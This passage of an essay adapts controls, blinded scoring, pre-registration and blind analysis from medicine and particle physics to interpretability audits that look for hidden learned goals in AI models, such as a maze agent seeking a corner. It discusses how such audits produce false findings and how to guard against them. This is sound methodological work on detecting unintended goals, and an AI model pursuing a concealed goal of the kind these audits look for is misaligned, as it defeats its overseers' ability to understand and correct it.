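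In a small demonstration, the paper's researchers fed 300 IMDb film reviews into BERT, a language model, with its weights set at random. They took the main directions of variation in each layer and found that several correlated with whether a review was positive or negative, at the conventional 5% significance level. A probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

A standard correction for multiple tests should remove the correlations. The probe's result is harder to dismiss, because a random network still gives the same word the same starting vector. A probe can therefore learn from its labelled examples that the vector for "terrible" goes with bad reviews, even though the network has learned nothing about reviews. Likewise, an untrained maze network still passes an image of the maze through its layers, so some channels will probably respond to the cheese just because it is in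 the image.

The remedy is to run the identical analysis on random copies of the same architecture and ask whether the trained network stands out. If the auditor's probe locates the corner with 85% accuracy in the trained agent and 80% in random ones, training accounts for only five points. A simple test uses the ranking:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

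If the trained network scores higher than all 19 random networks, p is 1/20, or 5%. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, testing against random networks eliminated some false discoveries from probes and greatly reduced many of the remaining effects.

Random networks wouldn't work well among the eight coded agents. They can't get through a maze, and their weights look untrained, so the auditor would spot them immediately. They are more useful as a separate check on any automatic step in her method, and the custodian can run that check without her.

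Random networks are also a weak control, as the paper acknowledges. Comparison with a random network can show that a finding doesn't depend on training, but if the finding does depend on training, the comparison can't show that it concerns a goal. For finer questions, the paper suggests resetting only one block of the network or using a partly trained version. Even then, several incompatible explanations may fit the trained network equally well. For the maze agent, a trained control that doesn't seek the corner is a more demanding comparison because it also navigates mazes competently and tracks cheese.

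### Keeping the scorer in the dark

In psychotherapy trials, patients know whether they are having therapy, and so do the therapists. Researchers can still have the patients interviewed afterwards by an assessor who doesn't know which of them had it. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* (2026) explains that this matters because an assessor's expectations often favour the treatment under test.

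In audits of learned goals, too, it may be impossible to blind an auditor who built the model or has read about it, but someone else can still score her findings blind. The scorer shouldn't know who wrote a finding, which tool produced it or, if possible, which answer is correct.

Hiding a finding's author and tool takes some editing. A finding that mentions "feature 355" came from a sparse autoencoder or a similar tool, and colleagues who often work together recognise each other's prose. The custodian can ask auditors to submit every finding on a short form that states the goal, the situations in which the model would pursue it, and the auditor's confidence. An assistant or an AI model can then rewrite the forms in a uniform style. Rewriting can improve a vague finding or spoil a precise one, so the auditor should approve the new version before the scorer sees it.

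The correct answer is harder to hide from the scorer, who has to judge whether a finding is correct. A matching test avoids this problem. The scorer receives the finding with a list of ten possible goals, only one of which is the model's, and chooses the goal that the finding describes best. Vague findings automatically score lower because they fit several goals. For example, if the finding is "tracks something in the upper part of the maze" and the list includes the top-right corner, the top-left corner and the top wall, the scorer would have to guess among those three and would be right about a third of the time.

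Before seeing the findings, the custodian should choose nine alternative goals that could plausibly have arisen from similar training. If the alternatives are absurd, the scorer can pick the right goal from almost any finding.

Two scorers should work independently so that the custodian can measure how often they agree. In the study by Moustgaard and colleagues, two of the researchers independently rated how subjective each outcome was, from 1 to 3, without seeing the trials' results, and settled disagreements by discussion.

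The custodian should also check whether the masking worked. The endometrial scratching study embedded a survey in two fertility trials to evaluate their blinding. A custodian could ask each scorer to guess which tool produced each finding. If scorers guess much better than chance, the forms are revealing the tool. Asking the auditor to guess which models are controls would be less informative, because a correct guess may only mean that her method works. Trials have a similar problem, since patients may guess they are on the real drug because they feel better.

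### Blinded ratings of features

Interpretability researchers have already used masked scoring, though for a different purpose. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could understand the features produced by a new sparse autoencoder (SAE) design. A standard SAE tends to underestimate how strongly its features are active. The gated version avoids this by computing which features are active separately from how strongly they are active.

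The researchers took features at random from both kinds of SAE. Five people rated 150 features from SAEs trained on Pythia-2.8B, and seven rated 192 from SAEs trained on Gemma-7B. Each rater saw the features in random order, without knowing which SAE or part of the network they came from. For each feature, the raters wrote an explanation if they could think of one and marked the feature as interpretable, not interpretable or maybe.

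The blinding partly failed. Because of a debugging problem, raters judged the features from Gemma's attention layers separately, so they knew which part of the network those features came from. Under the study's design, these made up a third of the Gemma features, or 64. The raters still didn't know whether a feature came from a gated or a standard SAE, which was the comparison that mattered, so the failure probably did little harm.

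The researchers scored the answers as 0, 1 or 2 and found an average advantage of 0.13 for the gated SAEs, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 and a p-value of 0.060. They concluded that gated features were at least comparable to standard ones but couldn't say that they were better. If the raters had known which SAE was the new one, they might have unconsciously favored it enough to bring the p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold.

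Rajamanoharan and colleagues call the study double-blind, a term MetaBLIND's researchers avoid in their main analyses because it is ambiguous. Stating who was blinded to what is clearer. The raters didn't know which SAE, layer or site had produced a feature, apart from the site in Gemma's attention layers.

Several of the same researchers later ran a similar blinded study of another design, the JumpReLU SAE, and again found comparable interpretability. Besides their blind case studies, Dunefsky and colleagues rated 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features without knowing which were which. They judged the transcoder features to be at least as interpretable as the SAE features.

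All these studies compare tools. A rater who marks a feature as interpretable reports that she can think of a convincing explanation for when it activates. She isn't testing whether the explanation is true, let alone whether the feature is related to what the network pursues. Features from random networks can also look interpretable, so a high rating doesn't even show that the network has learned anything.

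AI models have since taken over much of the scoring, as in the 2026 studies by Sheshadri and colleagues and by Wang, Bau and Wallace. AuditBench comes closer to testing claims about goals, since each guess is about what a particular model does. But its AI scorer was given the answer, so it could have scored guesses too generously. A matching test would avoid this with little extra effort.

An AI scorer is easier to mask than a person. The custodian controls everything in its prompt and can start a new session for each finding, so the scorer can't remember earlier findings or be told by others whose finding it is scoring. She should leave the audit record out of the prompt, because it names the tools, and check that the scorer doesn't favour findings written in its own style. If the auditor and the scorer are versions of the same model, they may share misunderstandings, so the custodian should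 also have people score a sample.

### What controls, codes and scorers cost

In an afternoon, a custodian can write a script that replaces the file names with codes and stores the key. A colleague outside the team can hold the key for free.

Control models cost more because they roughly double the number of models to train. The extra cost hardly matters for small maze agents. For language models trained by AuditBench's method, sixty controls would add about $1,800 for conversations, at the price assumed earlier, plus computing time.

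The auditor's time is the larger burden. If she needs a week for each model, eight coded models will take her eight weeks, and she will spend four of them on models with nothing to find. Using AI agents as auditors would save most of her time.

Scoring adds little time. If two scorers each spend ten minutes on each of eight findings, they need less than three hours between them. Rating individual features takes longer because there are so many. At three minutes each, the 342 ratings in the gated SAE study would have taken about 17 hours.

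These estimates assume that the developer can make a control. For a large model trained from scratch, a true control would be a second model trained the same way but without whatever produced the goal. Training it would be extremely expensive, and the developer would already have to know what produced the goal. An earlier version of the same model is cheaper, but it may already have the goal, and the auditor may recognise it because it is less capable. A developer can therefore use coded controls to measure how often an auditor's method raises false alarms on small or retrained models, but would have to assume that the rate is similar for its largest model.

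## Pre-registration: fixing the prediction and the test in advance

Coded controls measure how often an auditor reports a goal that isn't there, but they don't stop her from reporting her analyses selectively. With pre-registration, she writes down what she expects and how she will judge the result before running the test, and a third party stores the document with a date. She can't fit her prediction or criteria to the result because it doesn't exist yet, whereas in blind analysis the result exists but is hidden from her.

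### Registries, analysis plans and registered reports

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) traces modern pre-registration to parapsychology, where in the mid-1970s the journal editor Martin Johnson asked experimenters to state their hypotheses and outline their experiments before starting. Medicine adopted the practice on a much larger scale. A 1997 US law led the National Institutes of Health to build ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry that held 341,988 studies by June 2020, according to *Registering Study Analysis Plans (SAPs) Before Dissecting Your Data*.

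Researchers can commit themselves to different degrees. Trial registration names the primary outcome, the measure that decides whether the treatment worked, and any secondary ones. This guards against switched outcomes. If a drug fails to reduce deaths, its investigators can't quietly present lower blood pressure as the main result. The temptation is considerable, because even a useless drug tested on 12 independent outcomes has a good chance of reaching the usual 5% significance level on at least one:

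1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

An analysis plan fixes the hypothesis, the statistical test, the rules for excluding data and the number of observations in advance. Researchers then can't keep collecting data until they get the result they want. They also can't present an explanation they thought of afterwards as a prediction, which is called HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known).

In a registered report, reviewers judge the question and the method before anyone has results. If they accept the plan and the researchers follow it, the journal publishes the study even if the prediction fails. The reviewers may also catch a design flaw before anyone has spent money on the experiment.

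### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI).

| Effect on the primary outcome | Published before 2000, not registered | Published in 2000 or later, registered |
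|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 | 2 |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 25 |

The share of trials showing a benefit fell from 57% to 8%. In 12 of the 25 later trials, Kaplan and Irvin found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary one. If the investigators had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, about half could have claimed a success, close to the earlier rate.

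However, investigators had registered all the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones, so we can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin did rule out one alternative explanation, that later trials more often compared new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, because the share using placebos barely changed (60% and 64%). But they also mention that approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998, so perhaps fewer of the later drugs worked.

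"Registered" here also means only that a trial was registered before publication, not necessarily before it began. Twelve of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 1997, when ClinicalTrials.gov didn't exist, so their investigators can't have registered them there at the outset.

*Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, by contrast, found that registered trials of new cancer drugs favoured the drug as often as unregistered ones did, even after adjusting for sample size, blinding and industry sponsorship. This comparison was also not randomised, and one suggested explanation for the result is that companies registered the trials they expected to succeed.

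### Outcomes that change after registration

Investigators can register one outcome and report another. To find out how often they do, *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. It compared the outcomes in each article with those in the protocol or registry entry from before the trial began. If an article declared a change, it counted the outcome as correctly reported.

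The investigators correctly reported 76% of the 97 primary outcomes and 55% of the 818 secondary outcomes they had specified in advance. They also reported 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new, more than five per trial. Overall, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had at least one discrepancy.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received, although all five journals had endorsed the guideline that requires authors to declare such changes.

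These figures don't show how badly the changes misled readers, because the team didn't judge whether each one made the treatment look better. A 2015 review that they cite found that, across 27 studies, a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Eight of those studies also looked at the effect of these discrepancies, which favoured statistically significant results in half the trials.

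A registration restrains researchers only if someone compares it with what they report. In the COMPare project, this comparison took between one and seven hours per trial. In an audit of a learned goal, the custodian could make the comparison and attach to the finding a list of departures from the registration.

Registered reports give journals less reason to prefer positive results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles. Researchers chose which format to use, and they may prefer registered reports for ideas they doubt. Many of the registered reports also repeated earlier studies. Some of the gap is therefore due to what researchers chose to test.

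### The debate in machine learning

van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, proposed the practice for natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. They found only four papers in the field's main archive that mentioned it. Their forms ask for the hypothesis, the data, the model settings and the planned analysis. For a study of a system's mistakes, they also ask what kinds of error the researchers expect to find, which is close to asking an auditor what goal she expects.

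Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, designed a two-part form for studies that train a model to predict something. Before training, researchers state the question, the data and the measure of success. Before testing, they describe the finished model and say whether they have already seen the test data.

An earlier study of social media posts shows why the measure of success matters. Researchers could predict almost perfectly whether a post would get at least ten re-posts, because very few posts do. When they used the same dataset and kind of model to predict the number of re-posts, the model accounted for only about 35% of the variation. Someone who tried both could publish only the more impressive result.

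Six doctoral students then used the form when predicting depression in teenagers from survey answers. Five saw benefits in it. The researchers also asked what the students would do after a disappointing test result, and three of the six described plans that involved going back to the test data, which the form was meant to discourage. With six students and no comparison group, the study can't show whether the form improves results, but it suggests that people can fill it in without accepting its purpose.

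Søgaard and colleagues present their discussion as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. The sceptic argues that people defend an idea harder once they have publicly committed to it, and that registration will push researchers towards safe hypotheses. He adds that negative results are harder to establish in this field. A researcher needs only one setting where a technique helps to show that it can, but she has to try many to show that it doesn't, and registration doesn't make that work easier.

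As a compromise, the paper proposes requiring registration only where society can tolerate little risk of error, as in medical or legal applications. This would exempt most interpretability research, but not an audit that helps a developer decide whether to release a powerful model, since wrongly clearing the model could do serious harm.

### Rubin's objection

Rubin (2020) raises a more basic objection in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*. He reviews 17 claimed benefits of registration and concludes that readers can get the same information in other ways. Registration provides historical transparency by showing readers how the final analysis differs from the original plan. Rubin prefers contemporary transparency, which means explaining clearly why the analysis was chosen, making data and code public, and showing that the conclusion holds under other reasonable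 analyses.

Suppose a researcher planned to use test A but used test B. In Rubin's view, readers should ask whether B is a good test, and they can answer without knowing about A. Likewise, if a hypothesis follows from established theory, a result supports it equally well whether the researcher thought of it before or after seeing the data.

Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, recommend both registration and multiverse analysis, a method that fits Rubin's argument. In a multiverse analysis, researchers report the result under every reasonable combination of choices. Bell and Kampman note that a registered analysis still uses only one combination, so it can't show whether another would have given a different result.

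Rubin's argument is strong when readers can redo the analysis, as anyone can with the published maze network. But outsiders usually can't obtain the weights of a commercial model, and even its developer can't try every layer, direction and steering strength. In such cases, a dated plan is one of the few checks available.

Readers also can't tell from public data how many tests a researcher tried and dropped. Rubin would reply that dropped tests matter only if they bear on the same claim. In his example, someone tests 20 colours of jelly bean for a link with acne. He says she has to count all 20 tests if she claims that jelly beans in general cause acne, but not if she claims only that green ones do. Searching a network for a goal is like testing the general claim, because each layer or direction the auditor tries is another chance to confirm the same goal. Readers therefore need to know how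 many she tried.

### Assumptions that nobody states

When an auditor says that part of a network causes corner-seeking, she relies on assumptions about her method. Activation patching, for instance, could change the behaviour by switching on a route through the network that is normally dormant. *Position* calls the assumption that this doesn't happen pathway exclusivity.

Its 2026 audit covered 30 interpretability papers, and the two coders found no section dedicated to such assumptions in any of them. But they worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could easily have missed a section in the body of a paper. An accompanying audit of ten papers included the main texts. It also found no dedicated section, though six of the ten papers discussed their assumptions in part. The authors hand-picked those ten papers, and one person coded them.

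The two coders of the larger audit agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, mostly because they differed over whether informal remarks about limitations counted. We can fairly conclude that sections dedicated to assumptions are rare, but not that researchers never think about their assumptions.

*Position* recommends that authors say whether a claim is causal, name the method that supports it, list the assumptions, test or stress them, and explain how the conclusion would change if they failed. A registration form could include a field for each of these. This would close the disclosure gap, and because the auditor would list her assumptions before seeing the result, she couldn't leave one out because the result made it inconvenient.

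A form can't show whether an assumption is true. In one study that *Position* discusses, researchers changed a model's behaviour by patching the direction they believed represented a feature. Activating a different direction, at right angles to the first, produced the same change. A form wouldn't prompt an auditor to list that possibility if she hadn't already thought of it.

### A sample registration

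Formally registered interpretability studies are hard to find. The maze team's written predictions came fairly close, but they were about what the team would conclude and didn't specify a test that could prove the team wrong.

Leavitt and Morcos show how to turn a vague claim into one that a test could refute. They begin with the claim that neurons selective for particular features are "the foundation" of how a network functions, which no result could contradict. In their final version, they predict that removing neurons selective for curves will reduce accuracy on round objects, and that removing more selective neurons will reduce it more. They also state a rival hypothesis, that the network spreads each feature over many neurons, in which case removing a combination of neurons should do more damage than removing single ones.

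An auditor could do the same for a maze agent. Suppose she has explored one agent, trained like the one Mini and colleagues studied, and found a direction in its activations that seems to promote corner-seeking. She now registers a claim about a second agent, which the custodian will train in the same way, from new random weights, after she has filed the form.

| Entry | What the auditor registers |
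|---|---|
| Stated goal | Besides seeking cheese, the agent seeks the top-right corner of the maze. |
| Rival goals | It seeks only the cheese. Or it prefers to go up or right at every fork, wherever the corner is. |
| Intervention | My script computes a "corner direction" from the new agent's activations and adds it at one middle layer, at the strength I used on the first agent. For comparison, it adds a random direction of the same length. |
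| Main assumption | The edit changes where the agent goes, not whether it can navigate. To check this, the edited agent must finish 95 of 100 mazes that have no forks. If it doesn't, I will claim only that the edit disturbs movement. |
| Unseen environments | 200 mazes that the custodian generates after I file this form. At the fork, one of the paths leading left and down goes to the corner and the other to the cheese. A path leading up or right is a dead end. |
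| Predicted behaviour | Without any edit, the agent takes the corner path at least twice as often as the dead end. With the corner direction, it takes the corner path in at least 10 percentage points more of the mazes than with the random direction. |
| Result that refutes the claim | Either prediction fails. If the agent takes the dead end as often as the corner path, I will favour the "up or right" rival. |
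| Exclusions | None. A run that never reaches the fork counts as not taking the corner path. |
| Attempts allowed | One. The custodian may repeat it only if the script crashes, or train a new agent if this one reaches the cheese in fewer than 95% of training mazes. |

The unusual mazes help distinguish the stated goal from other explanations of the agent's behavior. In most mazes, an agent that prefers to go up or right will also end up near the top-right corner. In the unusual mazes, that preference leads to a dead end.

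The 10-point threshold makes a lucky pass unlikely. Suppose the corner direction does nothing, and the agent takes the corner path in 30% of the mazes under both edits. If we treat the runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 200) ≈ 4.6 percentage points

Chance alone would then produce a gap of 10 points or more in about 1.5% of tests. If the direction adds 20 points, the gap will reach that threshold about 98% of the time. The limit on attempts matters just as much, because with ten independent attempts a useless direction would have a 14% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.985¹⁰).

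### Exploring first and registering later

The auditor couldn't have filled in this form before she explored the first agent. Before Mini and colleagues looked at the layer, nobody could have named its cheese-tracking channels, such as channel 55. A form filled in at the start of their project would have contained little more than "look for channels that respond to something".

Van Miltenburg and colleagues quote the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, who say they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses before looking at the data. Much of the work on language models also arrives at its hypotheses this way. Søgaard and colleagues mention a 2019 study of a multilingual model, which found that knowledge transferred best between languages with similar structures. The researchers could hardly have known beforehand which comparisons would be interesting.

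An auditor should explore freely and label what she finds as exploratory. She then fixes the layer, the script and the steering strength, and registers a test on material she hasn't seen. Sometimes she has to register a procedure instead of its outcome. For example, channel 55 of a newly trained agent will probably do something quite different from channel 55 of the agent she explored, so she registers a rule for choosing channels, such as taking the 11 whose activity best predicts the position of the cheese in the maze.

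A developer can't easily train a second copy of its largest model, but the custodian can instead hold back some situations and test the original model on those. This can confirm a finding about that model, but it is weaker evidence about whether the auditor's method works on others. Each held-back set is also good for only one test. If the auditor sees a poor result, adjusts her method and tries the same set again, the second result is exploratory.

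### Registering a result that is already known

An auditor with a copy of a maze agent can run it through 200 mazes in minutes and then register what she saw as a prediction. An investigator can't do this with a five-year heart trial, which is impossible to run in secret.

Søgaard and colleagues use an imaginary study by the Greek physician Hippocrates to show how a researcher can register a hypothesis after seeing the results. Hippocrates hypothesizes that the heart is the seat of compassion and that the brain is the seat of rational thought. He examines some wounded soldiers, sees that only the hypothesis about the brain fits, and registers that one. The date on his registration is genuine, but what he registered was not a prediction, and readers will not learn that his other hypothesis failed.

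New test material solves part of this problem. If the auditor privately tries 20 directions that do nothing, there is a 26% chance that at least one passes the test in the form by luck. If she registers that one, it has only a 1.5% chance of passing again on the custodian's new agent and new mazes.

A researcher who tests a prediction on new material still knows what she learned from earlier material. If she has watched one agent run to the corner, she can predict that a second will do the same, and she will probably be right. Pre-registration fixes when she commits to the prediction but doesn't remove that knowledge, so her success is weak evidence that her method works.

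Many registries let researchers keep entries private, so a researcher could also register several claims and reveal only the one that passes. To prevent this, the custodian should hold every registration and publish them all, including the failures. Hofman and colleagues suggest that researchers save their forms in the project's code repository. This is convenient, but a programmer can backdate a saved version, so someone outside the team should also receive a copy.

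These precautions matter more when AI agents do the auditing, because an agent can run thousands of private trials overnight. If the custodian keeps the model on a server that logs each run, as in sequential unmasking, she can treat the runs made before registration as exploratory.

### What it costs

Van Miltenburg and colleagues say that registration adds little work, because researchers have to plan their studies anyway. Hofman and colleagues' students completed both parts of the form, did the modelling and were interviewed in 90 minutes, though the problem and data were already prepared. The maze form would take longer, perhaps a day, because the auditor has to finish her script and choose her thresholds first. Checking the audit could take up to seven more hours, if it takes as long as checking a trial did in COMPare.

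The confirmatory test takes more work. New mazes and a new agent are easy to produce, but new situations for a large model have to be designed and kept secret. A registered report also needs qualified reviewers before work can start. An audit with a release date a few weeks away leaves no time for journal review, though a reviewer from another team might approve the plan within days.

The auditor also loses some flexibility. One student in the study by Hofman and colleagues had registered a plan to fill gaps in the survey data with the average answer. The student later decided that the most common answer would work better but kept to the plan, even though the form has a space for declaring changes. An auditor who finds a fault in her method should correct it and declare the change, so that readers can treat that part of the result as exploratory. If she notices the model doing something dangerous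 that her plan didn't mention, she should report it at once and label it as unregistered.

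## Blind analysis: tuning the method while the result is hidden

An auditor who registers a plan has to choose her method before she sees the data. Blind analysis lets her keep adjusting the method on real data while a custodian hides the result, so she can't favour the adjustments that give the answer she wants. When she declares the method final, the custodian reveals the result, and she reports it whatever it is.

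### Why physicists hide their own results

In 1932, Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. He could not calculate the ratio without the exact angle between the electron source and the detector, so he kept that angle hidden from himself. He asked his machinist to pick an angle near 340 degrees, and measured it accurately only when the rest of the work was finished. Klein and Roodman's review, *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (2005), quotes his warning that it is easy to "unconsciously work toward a certain value".

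Four measurements of the speed of light from the 1930s, made with different techniques, were all too low by about 17 kilometres per second. A later study suggested that investigators had looked for errors until their result came close to the accepted value, then stopped looking.

Klein and Roodman checked whether particle physicists had done the same. They compared past measurements of four quantities, including the neutron's lifetime, with the published average at the time and with the modern value. They used χ² (chi-squared), which adds up how far measurements lie from a given value relative to their stated errors. With about 83 measurements, it should come to about 83 if the errors are right. It was 131 around the earlier averages and 250 around the modern values, so the measurements lay closer to what physicists believed at the time. Klein and Roodman don't call this proof of bias, because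 experiments that share a technique can also share an undiscovered flaw.

Measurements can also agree with each other too well. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* (Roodman, 2003) gives the example of 14 measurements of the ratio between two particle lifetimes. Their χ² was 4.5 when about 13 was expected, and agreement that close happens by chance only 1.5% of the time.

The other reason for blinding was that physicists had produced signals by the way they selected data. They choose rules, called cuts, that discard most of the events they record. Harrison's *Blind Analysis* describes a CERN group that reported in the 1960s that a particle called the A2 had two mass peaks instead of one. Theorists speculated about the split for years. In 1971 the group's spokesman revealed that the group had thrown out whole runs that didn't show the split, supposedly because of poor running conditions.

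In 1984, the Crystal Ball collaboration announced a new particle, the zeta, based on a peak in its data. The peak vanished without one particular cut. The physicists had chosen their cuts while looking at the data. When they analysed a second batch blind, they found no zeta.

It doesn't take much tuning to create a signal. Klein and Roodman imagine 2,500 background events and ten cuts, each of which should keep 90% of them. If the physicist picks each cut by watching the result, and each then keeps 1% more events in the interesting region than it should, the surplus is:

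(1.01¹⁰ − 1) × √(2,500 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 3.1 standard deviations

Physicists call a result of three standard deviations "evidence". Klein and Roodman say that reaching a 1% bias on every cut, or rule for selecting data, would take some effort or an initial lucky fluctuation. An auditor who steers a network makes similar choices when she picks the layer, the strength of the edit and the mazes to count.

### The hidden signal box

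Around 1990, physicists working on experiment E791 at Brookhaven National Laboratory looked for a kaon, an unstable particle, that decayed into a muon and an electron. Standard theory said this shouldn't happen. If it did, the two products would have a combined mass close to the kaon's and almost no sideways momentum, so the event would fall inside a small rectangle on a plot of those two quantities. The physicists worked in four steps:

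1. They hid every event inside the rectangle.
2. They tuned their cuts on the events outside it.
3. They estimated from those events how many ordinary decays would stray into the rectangle.
4. They fixed the cuts and opened the box.

The box was empty, so the researchers published an upper limit on how often the decay occurs. They hadn't seen which events were in the box before opening it, so they couldn't have adjusted a cut to remove an inconvenient event.

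The method works only if the physicists know where a signal would appear and can estimate the background without looking there. Klein and Roodman also advise making the hidden box a little larger than the expected signal region, so that physicists can set its final boundaries blind too. According to Symmetry's *The facts and nothing but the facts*, the physicists who found the Higgs boson had seen hints of a particle at a mass of about 125 gigaelectronvolts in data from 2011. They hid the range around that mass in the new data until they had checked their model on the rest.

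A steering experiment on a maze agent can also have a two-dimensional box. If the auditor wants to test the corner direction from the sample registration, the custodian hides only the runs that use that direction in a maze where the agent must choose between the corner and the cheese.

| | Mazes without a fork | Mazes with a fork |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Open: they show how much any edit disturbs the agent | Open: they show how often the agent takes the corner path anyway |
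| Corner direction | Open: they show whether the agent can still navigate | Hidden until the method is final |

The auditor can use the open runs to find the strongest edit that still lets the agent finish a maze, and to set her rules for handling failed runs. She can't use them to choose the edit strength that sends the agent to the corner most often. To leave a margin, the custodian should also hide mazes in which the two paths separate for only a few squares.

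### A secret number added to the answer

Hiding one region of the data, called a box, works well when physicists are searching for a few events in a known place. In a precision measurement, nearly all the data contribute to one number, so physicists hide that number instead.

The KTeV collaboration was the first to do this by adding a secret offset. It was measuring a quantity called ε′/ε, which describes a slight difference between the behaviour of matter and antimatter. Two earlier experiments had disagreed about its value by about 2.5 standard deviations, so any result was likely to please one side. KTeV's program displayed:

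hidden value = s × (ε′/ε) + C

Here C is a secret constant and s is secretly either +1 or −1. The program drew C from a bell curve with a width of about 0.006, several times larger than any value that theorists expected. The physicists could see how much each change to their analysis moved the answer, but not its true value. Because s was hidden, they couldn't tell whether the answer had gone up or down. Two groups worked with different secret constants, then switched to the same one to compare results while still blind. The collaboration removed the offset a week before announcing the result.

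An offset doesn't hide the result if a graph reveals it. The BABAR collaboration was measuring a difference between particles called B mesons and their antiparticles, and anyone who plotted the two separately could see it. Its physicists at first flipped and shifted the plots, and later plotted only the two combined. A recording of the agent in a steering experiment would also reveal the result, so the auditor could receive only numbers.

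### The muon g−2 experiment

Physicists at Fermilab have used the most elaborate version of the secret offset. A muon is a heavier relative of the electron that behaves like a tiny magnet. A number called g describes its magnetic strength, and the muon anomaly is half the amount by which g exceeds 2. Unknown particles could alter the anomaly slightly. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026) write in *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* that an earlier experiment at Brookhaven had come to differ from theory by about 3.5 standard deviations. The Fermilab team therefore knew both values that people would compare with its result, the Brookhaven measurement and the theoretical prediction.

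The Muon g-2 team sends muons round a magnetic ring and measures how fast their spins turn relative to their orbit. The measurement depends on a clock, so outsiders hid the result by secretly detuning the clock. According to *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* (2022), only two people, both outside the collaboration, knew its true frequency. *Alignment of the straw tracking detectors for the Fermilab Muon g-2 experiment* (2020) adds that the clock sat in a covered, locked crate, which independent Fermilab scientists checked every week. The 2020 paper says the detuning could shift the measured frequency by up to 75 parts per million, whereas the 2022 report gives a range of 25.

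Each analysis group also added its own offset in software, as *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021) explains. The group chose a phrase, and a standard program used it to generate a random number, ΔR, without displaying it. The measured frequency ω and the number R that the group saw were related by:

ω = ω_ref × [1 − (R − ΔR) × 10⁻⁶]

Here ω_ref is a fixed reference frequency. The program drew ΔR almost evenly from −24 to +24 parts per million. The disputed gap between theory and the Brookhaven result was 2.4 parts per million, so about nine in ten offsets would be larger than it. The same phrase always gave the same offset, so a group could repeat its analysis and see what had changed.

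*Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team removed the two layers of secrecy for the final data, collected in runs between 2020 and 2023. Five groups had analysed the muon frequency independently. Shortly before the end of the analysis, they switched to a common software offset and compared results. The comparison exposed small problems in two of the seven analyses that went into the final average. Fixing them changed the results by a few parts per billion, against a total uncertainty of 139. Since the clock's frequency was still secret, nobody could know whether a fix moved the answer towards theory or away from it.

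The team then froze every part of the calculation, including the magnetic field measurements, before learning the clock's frequency. Combined with data from earlier runs, the new data gave a value of 0.001165920705 for the anomaly, with an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion.

The software layer relies on good faith, because each group knows its own phrase and could presumably work out the offset. The clock gives stronger protection. An auditor who adds an offset in her own script is also relying on good faith. A custodian who runs the maze agent on a server and returns only shifted numbers would give protection closer to the clock's.

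### Why one offset doesn't hide the best layer

An offset keeps a physicist from working towards a particular value. It gives less protection in a steering experiment, where the auditor usually wants the largest effect she can find and can tell which is largest without knowing the true values.

Suppose she adds the corner direction at one layer at a time. The effect is the share of mazes in which the agent takes the corner path, minus the share when she adds a random direction instead. The custodian adds a secret constant of −17 percentage points to every effect. With invented numbers for five layers, the auditor would see the right-hand column:

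| Layer | Measured effect (points) | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1 | −16 |
| 6 | −4 | −21 |
| 8 | +9 | −8 |
| 10 | +3 | −14 |
| 13 | −2 | −19 |

Layer 8 comes first in both columns, six points ahead of layer 10, because the constant cancels when she subtracts one effect from another:

(9 − 17) − (3 − 17) = 9 − 3 = 6

She can pick layer 8, declare her method final and report nine points once the custodian removes the offset. The blinding works as designed but doesn't prevent this selection. A secret sign would help only a little, because even if it reversed the order, putting layer 8 last and layer 6 first, she would still know that the largest effect was at one of those two.

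The custodian could use a different offset for each layer, so that the auditor would have to choose a layer for other reasons, such as how well the agent still navigates. But if she tried ten strengths at one layer, she could rank them because they would share an offset, so every combination of layer and strength needs its own. The server would also have to refuse requests for an edit of strength zero, because the effect is close to zero and the number returned would be roughly the offset.

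A single offset suits a team that is repeating a published measurement. A team repeating Mini and colleagues' test of channel 55 with its own code might correct errors only until its result was close to the published 0.647. If the server adds a secret offset to the result, the team has to decide on other grounds whether its code is correct.

### Data that stay sealed

Some physicists develop the whole analysis on one part of the data and keep the rest sealed. In a search for bursts of gravitational waves, the LIGO team tuned its method on 10% of the data, then left that 10% out of the final result. For its first publication, the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory team developed its analysis on 70% of its data and used the sealed 30% as a check.

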